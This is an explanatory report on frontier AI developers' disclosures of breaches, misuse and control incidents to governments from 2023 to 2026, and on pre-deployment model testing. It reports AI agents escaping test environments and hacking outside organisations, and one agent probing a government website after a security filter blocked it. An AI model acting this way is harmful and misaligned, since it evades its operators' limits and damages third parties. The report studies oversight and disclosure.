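# What frontier AI developers have told governments about breaches, misuse and safety failures, 2023 to 2026

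## What it means for an AI developer to inform a government

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of what goes wrong at these companies concerns governments, including intrusions into their networks and the use of their models by criminals and foreign states. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that some of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). For most of the period since 2023, hardly any AI-specific law required developers to report such incidents, so officials knew what the companies chose to tell them and what victims, researchers and journalists revealed.

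There are six main companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google makes Gemini, largely through its laboratory Google DeepMind. Meta, which owns Facebook, makes the Muse models and previously released the Llama series. Microsoft trains its own models and is a large investor in OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes the chatbot Grok. By October 2026 it was called SpaceXAI, and Musk had promised to rename it again, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*.

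### Breaches, misuse and control incidents

A security breach is unauthorised access to a developer's systems, secrets or models by an outsider or a member of staff. The most serious kind is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because whoever has them can run the model. Misuse is harmful use of a model by a person or a state, such as a fraudster using a chatbot to write scam letters. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set, without any human wanting the harm. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act on computers as well as answer questions.

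American officials came to something like this division only in 2026. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, proposed two categories. The first covered attacks on AI, such as model theft or the poisoning of training data. The second covered harm that comes from using AI or from its failure, so it included both a spy's use of AI in a hacking campaign and a model's own malfunctions. By October, NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, had defined control incidents separately in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or a body of information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

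The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. When an agent breaks into another firm's servers, the developer has a control incident and the victim has an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and the two firms may have to report to different offices. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, resembles theft, but the copier typically gets those outputs by using the model as a customer would. Raunak and Cihon classify one form of distillation, making an uncensored copy, as misuse. Their list of malfunctions also includes invented facts and excessive flattery, which are model failures but not control incidents in the sense above.

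This report separates breaches, misuse and control incidents because a developer has different incentives to disclose each. In a breach, the developer is the victim, with trade secrets to protect and some embarrassment to avoid. When it catches a customer misusing a model, it is closer to a witness, and publicizing the catch may improve its reputation. In a control incident, its own product caused the damage, possibly to a third party who could sue. Companies are therefore probably most forthcoming about misuse, but this is a guess based on incentives and needs to be checked against the cases.

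### Which government, and which part of it

A company's statement that it has informed "the authorities" is vague, because government offices have different powers. Police and intelligence services can pursue whoever is responsible. In the United States these are chiefly the FBI, which investigates federal crimes and foreign spying, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Cyber agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warn potential victims and help them repair the damage. Regulators can demand documents and impose penalties. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports that state law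 now requires for a narrow class of events. Legislators can summon executives and change the law, but they cannot secure a company's computer systems.

Government safety institutes are the easiest of these bodies to misunderstand. They test advanced models, often before release and by agreement with developers, which is a different job from receiving incident reports. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and collaborative research, under voluntary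 agreements. Giving an institute a model to test shows it something about what the model can do, but does not inform it of a recent security breach at the developer.

The American centre has had three names, which vary across documents by year. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST records. By 12 October 2026, when its British counterpart used the new name in print, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed President Trump's decision to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported in September. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'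 Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that during a nationwide grounding of flights in November, the Secretary of Homeland Security reminded a reporter who had asked about AI that "we call it 'SI' around here". American official papers from that autumn also use "SI" instead of "AI".

A report made to one government office does not reliably reach others. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites the US government's count for all types of cyber incidents: 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements, 13 forms, 10 websites, and only three agencies that accept another agency's form. US states with affected citizens also have their own rules, as do other countries. India requires a report within six hours.

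Other countries also matter because an agent running in California can reach a server anywhere. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that year's incidents, describes an agent whose download was blocked by a security filter during a routine data-gathering task. The agent then probed the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, for a weakness. The attempt failed, but if it had succeeded, the Australian government would have had the most urgent need to know, and informing the US government would not have met that need.

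### Publication is not notification

Notification means telling a government body or an affected party about an event directly, and publication means telling everyone. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists them separately among its ten voluntary practices. The eighth is to coordinate with affected parties, the ninth is to notify government, and the tenth is to share information publicly. A company can do any one of these without doing the other two.

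The industry draws a similar distinction between incident reporting and information sharing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that several of the large developers set up, defined incident reporting in slides for the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), as a formal notification to a designated government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. The notification comes after the event, within a fixed period, and typically goes one way, from company to authority. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society about weaknesses and threats. The Forum runs a channel for this exchange but takes no part in mandatory reporting. It also advised governments not to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, and not to set deadlines too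 short for thorough analysis. There is a decent argument for the first piece of advice, since engineers will speak less candidly if they fear that every remark will become a legal filing, but it also suits companies that want to make fewer filings.

Telling an official directly, rather than publishing a blog post, matters when somebody could still close a security hole or preserve evidence. A blog post has no addressee, so nobody at the agency has to read or answer it. The company publishes it when it is ready, and usually leaves out the account names, network addresses and victims' identities that an investigator would need. If the company has already shut down a fraud ring and no victim remains exposed, a published account may serve the police nearly as well as a private one. Healey argues that governments should first settle what action or decision a cyber report is for, because that determines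 how fast it must come and what it must contain.

A developer can publish a report without informing the government concerned, or do the reverse. It might publish a long and frank report on a rogue agent while the ministry whose server the agent had probed learns of it from a newspaper. Another developer might tell a cyber agency about an unrepaired software flaw, and both might then keep quiet so that attackers do not learn of it. This silence is often right, at least for a while, but it leaves other potential victims uninformed and the public unable to judge how the company or the agency behaved.

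### Four dates and two delays

The table shows the four dates that outline any case, using an invented example in which an intruder copies files from a developer's network.

| Date | What it marks | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The intrusion, misuse or agent's action begins | 3 March |
| Discovery | The company learns of it | 17 March |
| Notice | The company tells the government concerned | 28 April |
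| Publication | Anyone can know of it | 16 June |

The detection delay, from event to discovery, was 14 days here and depends mostly on how well the company monitors its own systems. The discovery-to-notice delay was 42 days and depends mostly on what people decided once they knew. Together they make 56 days from event to notice, which is the figure a victim will care about. But the total can mislead about the company's conduct, because a company that took 54 days to notice an intruder and two more to call the FBI would also have a total of 56, even though its failure was in monitoring rather than candour. The publication date shows whether the government heard before the public. In this case it knew 49 days earlier. If a newspaper had broken the story on 20 April, officials would have learned little from the company's notice.

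If the event affects several governments, each has its own delay. Suppose the same company had told the FBI on 20 March and a foreign ministry, whose documents were among the stolen files, on 28 April. The delay would be three days for the FBI and 42 days for the ministry, and an average would be accurate for neither.

Discovery is the hardest of the four dates to fix, because companies learn about incidents gradually. In the best-documented case of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal OpenAI team had seen problematic behaviour by late May, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, but the company connected its agents with the intrusion only on 20 July. The team could not have known about the break-in in May, because it had not happened yet. But counting from the first warning makes the delay more than seven weeks longer than counting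 from 20 July, and a company has an obvious reason to prefer the later date. Publication can also come before the developer's own discovery, as it did here. Hugging Face published news of the intrusion on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose model was responsible.

There is no settled convention for vague dates either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a survey of reporting schemes, lists among the unresolved questions whether a month and year are enough when nobody knows the day, and how a report should express doubt about a date. If a delay starts in "late May", its length is a range of days, and a single number would be falsely precise.

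### What the visible record leaves out

Most notices to governments are confidential and normally leave no public trace. A developer may therefore have told the FBI about a breach even if there is no public sign that it did. Establishing that it sent no notice requires a statement to that effect from the company or the agency, or testimony or documents from people who were in a position to know. A company's claim that it did notify a government also needs checking. If the company says only "We informed the relevant authorities", without naming an agency or a date, we cannot calculate how long it took to report.

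The other gap is in public records of the failures themselves. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. That record must reach a person who reports it, and the report must then be picked up by the database and fit its definitions. If every filter let through four cases in five, a made-up and probably generous rate, only about a quarter would reach the database. The chances also vary by case. A shocking chatbot reply in English that spreads on social media will very likely be included, while an intrusion recorded only in the developer's own logs very likely will not be, unless the developer reports it.

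Incident databases draw heavily on the press, which biases them further. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed in filings to the US securities regulator, notes that such databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The study could cover only companies registered with that regulator, so it left out OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any registered company except Google's parent, Alphabet.

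The known control incidents are a highly selected sample. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that their collection cannot show how often agents depart from their limits, because it includes only cases that somebody both observed and disclosed. Even developers lack complete lists. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of the four incidents it eventually reported. Johnson reported in October that many researchers at the frontier companies thought it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes had gone unrecorded over the summer. Nobody has counted these escapes, so the figure is an informed guess.

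Notices missing from the public record make developers look more secretive than they were, while failures missing from it make them look safer and may also hide some secrecy. There is little reason to think these errors cancel out, since nobody outside the companies and agencies knows how large either one is. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will have a longer list of known failures than one that does neither, so the number of known incidents is a poor measure of a company's carelessness.

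## The 2023 breach OpenAI kept to itself, and how later security breaches were handled

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board of directors, but they did not tell the public, the FBI or anyone else in law enforcement. The New York Times revealed the breach on 4 July 2024, citing two anonymous people who knew of the incident. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran the article, under the title *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

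OpenAI confirmed the breach. A spokesperson said the company had told its board and employees and had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). The claim that OpenAI did not tell the FBI comes from the two anonymous sources, but the company did not dispute it in its statements to either outlet.

Of the four dates in this case, only the date the story broke is exact. The intrusion happened "early" in 2023, and OpenAI discovered it at some point up to April. Employees learned of it at a staff meeting on an unspecified day in April, between 431 and 460 days before the public did. OpenAI had not notified law enforcement by the time the story broke.

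### OpenAI's two reasons

According to the two sources, the executives did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private person with "no known ties" to any foreign state.

The first reason is a fair one for not announcing the breach publicly. Customers had lost nothing and didn't need to do anything, and an announcement might have drawn other hackers to the same weakness. But that reason has little bearing on whether to call the FBI, because the victim was OpenAI, and stealing trade secrets is a federal crime whether or not the thief works for a foreign state.

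The second reason depends on how much OpenAI could know about the hacker. A company's own logs may show which account and network addresses an intruder used and which pages he copied, but the company cannot compel an email provider to name a customer, search a suspect's home or look through intelligence files. The phrase "no known ties" therefore partly reflects the limits of OpenAI's inquiry, and the public accounts do not explain how the executives formed their belief. A private individual can also sell what he steals. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Jackson that both mercenaries and state-backed groups were targeting AI companies. Still, no evidence has emerged that the executives were wrong about this hacker.

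### What the FBI added in the Google case

Google faced a comparable problem at the end of the same year, and court records show what the company could find out alone. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, worked on the data centres that train large AI models. According to his indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files, including designs for Google's own AI chips, to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied the text into a notes application and converted the notes to PDFs, which removed the markers that Google's monitoring software looked for.

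In December 2023, Google noticed only a later, smaller batch of uploads. According to The Wire China, which covered the trial, a Google investigator questioned Ding by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Ding was in fact in China, raising money for his own AI company, while an intern in California swiped his badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

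About 29 December someone outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google then searched his activity history, found the earlier uploads and referred him to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents learned that he was booked on a flight to Beijing on 7 January. They obtained a warrant within hours, searched his home on 6 January and took his passport. A week later they used a second warrant to search his personal accounts, where they found the files. Google could lock Ding's laptop and collect it from his house, but it had no power to search his home or personal accounts, or to take his passport.

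This history weakens OpenAI's second reason. Google knew its suspect's name, had his activity logs and spoke to him directly, but its first conclusion about him was wrong. OpenAI was judging an outsider, presumably with less evidence.

The case also shows how hard it can be to prove a foreign tie. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out part of the verdict, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* explains that he acquitted Ding of espionage because the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government, but upheld the theft conviction.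 Ding is appealing. The FBI had two search warrants and two years to prepare and still could not prove a foreign tie to the judge's satisfaction, so a quick answer about OpenAI's hacker was unlikely.

If OpenAI had called the FBI in the spring of 2023, the bureau could still have asked internet companies for records before they deleted them, compared the intruder's methods with those in other cases, and warned other AI developers if it found a match. By the time the Times article appeared, more than a year later, much of that evidence was probably gone.

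Calling the FBI would have been risky for OpenAI, because a criminal case can become public in ways the victim does not control. At Ding's trial, Google's security staff had to explain under questioning how they had missed him for so long, and a former defence intelligence official told The Wire China that the company's work on insider threats had been "horrific". The stolen material may not have seemed worth that risk. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that even her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. On balance, OpenAI's decision not to make the breach public was defensible, but its decision not to tell the FBI in confidence was much less so.

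### The Aschenbrenner memo

Some OpenAI employees feared that if one hacker could get in, China could too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems, sent board members a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024.

Aschenbrenner gave his version on 4 June 2024 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had first shown the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later, "a major security incident" prompted him to send it to a couple of board members. The board then pressed the company's leaders about security. The human resources department gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

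When OpenAI dismissed him months later, its main accusation was that he had leaked a document about safety planning, which he had shared with three outside researchers. He said that such sharing was normal practice at the time, and that the company told him explicitly it would have given him only a warning for it if he had not already received one over the memo.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation". *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report by the news site The Information that the company fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists, but his own account mentions three researchers, not journalists. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) describes the memo as the more likely cause of his firing, but this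 is the writer's inference. Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may regard the leak as the reason and the earlier warning as background, whereas Aschenbrenner says the warning turned a reprimand into a dismissal. The termination records would probably settle the matter, but they are not public.

It is unclear which incident he meant. The Times took him to be alluding to the forum breach, but OpenAI said it had dealt with that breach and told the board about it before he joined. This is plausible, since Fortune (2025) reports that he spent about a year at the company, which would mean he arrived around the spring or summer of 2023. But if OpenAI is right, the forum breach cannot be the incident that followed his memo by a few weeks. Either his chronology or the company's is wrong, or OpenAI had a second incident that an employee considered major. A footnote in the published transcript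 of the interview retracts an earlier link on the grounds that it was not to the incident he had in mind, but does not identify the right one.

### Whether employees could go to regulators

By either account, Aschenbrenner took his concerns to the board, not to a government. In July 2024, other OpenAI insiders alleged that the company's employment agreements made it hard to go to a government. Their lawyers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, on 1 July, and the Washington Post reported the complaint on 13 July. A press release from the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations. The most relevant is that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Another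 is that they had to give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers.

If the allegation is correct, an employee who wanted to tell the FBI about the forum breach would have needed permission from the executives who had decided not to. The lawyers called such clauses illegal, and a court might well have refused to enforce them, but few employees would want to test this, particularly with a lot of money at stake. Aschenbrenner said he turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because accepting it meant signing a non-disclosure agreement. Law360 reported in *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* that it was unclear whether the agreements in the complaint were still in force.

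In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 1 August 2024, Senator Charles Grassley asked how many employee requests to disclose information to federal authorities the company had received since 2023, what each concerned, and whether the company had allowed it (Grassley, 2024). A full answer would show whether anyone had asked to report the forum breach. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, though, because employees who expected a refusal might never have asked.

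### What the White House commitments left out

In July 2023, about three months after OpenAI told its staff about the breach, it joined several other developers in making eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them. Two are closely related to the forum breach but do not cover it.

One was to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. The companies promised to give access only to people whose jobs required it, to store the weights securely and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. The commitment applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. It did not mention conversations about how to build such models, which is what the hacker had copied.

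The other was to "work toward" sharing information among companies and governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The first of these, interpreted broadly, could include a network intrusion. But the companies' concrete promise was to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards, and they promised only to "engage closely" with governments as appropriate. They named no agency to notify, no deadline and no type of breach that would require a notice. OpenAI could therefore sign in July and keep the breach of its internal forum to itself for another year without breaking its promises. Even the later reporting laws would probably not have covered a theft of forum posts.

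If no agency had learned of the breach by July 2023, officials negotiated security promises with OpenAI without knowing that someone had broken into its systems a few months earlier, and they may not have known what to ask for.

### Five breaches compared

Three more breaches became public between November 2025 and May 2026. None led to a government notice that the company has announced.

The first came through Mixpanel, a firm that analysed web traffic for OpenAI. An attacker copied Mixpanel data that included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI users. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on 9 November. *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Mixpanel dated the detection to 8 November. OpenAI did not specify when Mixpanel told it about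 the investigation, but Mixpanel gave it the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day and began contacting the affected users. The notice mentioned no regulator or police force.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and restricted it to selected companies. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed that a handful of people in a private online forum had obtained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. They had not used it for cybersecurity purposes, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of access through a supplier's systems.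 According to The Next Web, it also said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The phrase "a report" suggests that Anthropic may have learned of the access from journalists, but does not establish this. The company did not say whether it had told any government about the access, although it did brief officials on what Mythos could do.

The third breach most resembles the one in 2023. Attackers had planted malicious code in TanStack, a widely used set of free software components, and the code infected two OpenAI employees' devices. From there the attackers reached some of the company's internal code repositories and took a small number of credentials. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), which OpenAI published on 13 May, reported no loss of customer data or intellectual property. OpenAI had hired a forensics firm and was working with the companies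 that run the affected software platforms, but again it mentioned no government.

| Breach | Began | Company learned | Government told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | No police notice by July 2024 | 4 July 2024, from the press |
| Google's chip secrets | 21 May 2022 | About 29 December 2023 | 5 January 2024 (FBI) | 6 March 2024, from prosecutors |
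| OpenAI users' data at Mixpanel | By 8 or 9 November 2025 | By 25 November 2025 | Not disclosed | 26 November 2025, from OpenAI |
| Access to Anthropic's Mythos | 7 April 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 21 April 2026, from the press |
| OpenAI's code repositories | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 13 May 2026, from OpenAI |

Google is the only company in the table known to have told law enforcement. Its spokesperson said that it "quickly referred the case", as NDTV reported. That is fair if the delay is measured from the tip about Beijing, which came seven days before the referral, but the interview on 8 December came 28 days before it. Detection took much longer, since Ding had begun uploading files 587 days before the tip. Even so, Ding could have been in China if Google had waited three more days to call the FBI.

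### Customer data, law or publicity

Affected users heard about the Mixpanel breach because their data had been taken and they needed to look out for fraudulent emails. The loss of customer data does not explain the other disclosures, since neither Ding nor the attackers in the TanStack case took any. Google still called the FBI about Ding, and OpenAI published an account of the TanStack case.

Privacy laws typically require companies to give notice when personal information leaks, so the effect of legal duty on disclosure is hard to separate from the effect of customer data being involved. Such laws may have influenced OpenAI's response to the Mixpanel breach, though the company attributed its openness to a commitment to transparency. No comparable duty seems to have forced Google to report Ding, but the law made the theft a crime that Google could report and the FBI could act on. The results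 went beyond recovering files, as the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four Chinese investment entities in October 2026 after the FBI's investigation, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

Publicity explains more of what companies published. Mixpanel had other customers, so OpenAI could not expect to keep that breach quiet, and security researchers had already described the malicious code in the TanStack attack. Anthropic commented on Mythos once Bloomberg had the story. In 2023, by contrast, only OpenAI and the hacker knew about the breach. OpenAI was also willing to publicise an attack it had defeated. In October 2024 it announced that its defences had blocked malicious emails sent to its staff by a suspected China-based group, as Fortune (2024) reported. That attack harmed no customers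 either, and the suspected foreign link made it better publicity for OpenAI.

Publicity does not explain why Google went to the FBI, however, since the referral stayed confidential for two months and led to an embarrassing trial. A simpler explanation, which also fits the two OpenAI notices, is that companies told the people whose help they needed. Google needed investigators with the power to search a house. OpenAI needed its users to watch for fraud in November 2025 and to update their Mac applications in May 2026, but in 2023 it had fixed the weakness and needed no help. This pattern rests on very few cases, and notices that remain confidential could contradict it. If it is right, governments will tend not to hear about breaches that a company can repair alone, even when officials could have used the information to protect someone else.

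## Letting government institutes test models before release, from 2023

In 2023, the同 year that OpenAI did not tell law enforcement about its breach, it and its rivals promised governments early access to new models. Pre-deployment access, which lets a government institute test a model before its release, dates from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park that November. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced there that leading companies and governments had committed to "work together on testing" new models before release, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. After the summit, technology secretary Michelle Donelan told MPs that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

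By spring 2024 the companies seemed to understand the agreement differently. Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with Britain's institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not meet burdensome requirements in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

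AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published in May, was more positive. It described "real engagement" from the leading companies and mentioned testing "a frontier model" before deployment. The reference to a single model is at least compatible with Politico's story. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that a committee of MPs had concluded that some developers had not given the institute access, and wanted the next government to name any that had refused. The MPs regarded a refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement. But a promise to "work together on testing" doesn't specify an institute, a deadline or a minimum level of access, so a company that tested its models only with the Americans could say it had kept its word.

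### The American agreements and the first joint tests

In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that set up a framework for its access to each company's major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. A NIST spokesperson declined to share the texts, citing "commercial sensitivities" (Nextgov/FCW, *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024).

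Britain probably gained from these agreements too. The two institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and NIST planned to work closely with the British institute on its feedback to the companies. The institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. These are the earliest posts on AISI's blog about tests of a single named model. Yet officials had already counted 16 models tested in the institute's first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*), so from the start the government knew a good deal more than it published.

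### The duty to report under Executive Order 14110

For a little over a year, American developers also had a legal duty to report. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. The threshold was initially 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

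A company above the threshold had to tell the department what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it secured them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make a model fail or do harm. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. Opponents thought it a stretch to apply a law about defence supplies to commercial software.

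In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in effect because they did not depend on the order, but the government lost its standing right to be told about a large training run before there was a model to test. The table compares the reporting requirement with voluntary testing, based on the testing terms NIST has announced.

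| Information | Executive Order 14110 | Voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs, planned or under way | Required | Not in the announced terms |
| Protection of the weights | Required | Not in the announced terms |
| The company's own red-team results | Required | Not in the announced terms |
| The government's own measurements | Not provided for | Provided |
| A breach or accident that has already happened | No explicit duty | Not in the announced terms |

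So the order would not have required a company to report an intrusion like the one at OpenAI. But an official who received a company's account of its security could at least have asked whether anyone had breached it.

### New agreements in Washington, less certain access in London

The US institute kept testing models after the change of administration, although many had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's policies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

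That left Meta as the only one of the six main developers without an announced agreement. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly called on Meta in June to submit its models. The programme is legally voluntary, but a company that depends on the administration's goodwill may find it hard to decline.

In August, the White House completed a voluntary testing framework. The order behind it asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date. CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the administration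 had still not published the framework. Later that month, the administration announced a separate voluntary accord with the companies.

Britain's position was weaker. In 2024 its government promised legislation to put AISI on a statutory footing, but two years later the institute still could not compel any company to share a model, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that by 9 September 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

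Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month, though if Politico was right, the second was at Washington's request. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the restriction may have begun earlier.

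The episode shows that a British institute's access to American models can depend on both the developer and the US government, which may pressure the developer to withhold access it wants to give.

### How a test works

The company and the institute normally agree on a memorandum before testing begins. The company then supplies a model, and NIST says that developers frequently reduce or remove its safeguards first. Safeguards are the trained refusals and automatic filters that stop a public model from helping with, say, a cyberattack. Without them, testers can measure roughly what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or got around the safeguards.

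The institute's staff give the model tasks and score the results. They might ask it questions, have it attack a practice network, or try to get past its safeguards. In the United States, some testing can take place in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a national security group that the US institute convenes. Test results are therefore more likely to reach several parts of the American government than an incident report sent to one office.

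Neither of NIST's announcements, in 2024 or 2026, gives a minimum length for a test. In February 2024 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the British institute to clarify how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a summary of a Financial Times report. Models tend to do better when testers give them more computing power and more attempts, so a hurried test can understate what a model can do.

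After testing, the institute tells the company what it found and may suggest improvements. The company decides whether to make them and when to release the model. The Financial Times summary noted that no policy stopped a developer from releasing a model that testers had found risky, and NIST still referred to "voluntary product improvements" in 2026. But the feedback can be useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests, and a company has good reason to fix a weakness before its customers find it.

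The institutes do not have to publish their test results. NIST has not explained who decides which of its results become public. AISI publishes more, but selectively, and some of its reports appear after the model is in use, so a test's publication date does not reliably show when the government learned what the model could do.

### What the tests of 2026 found

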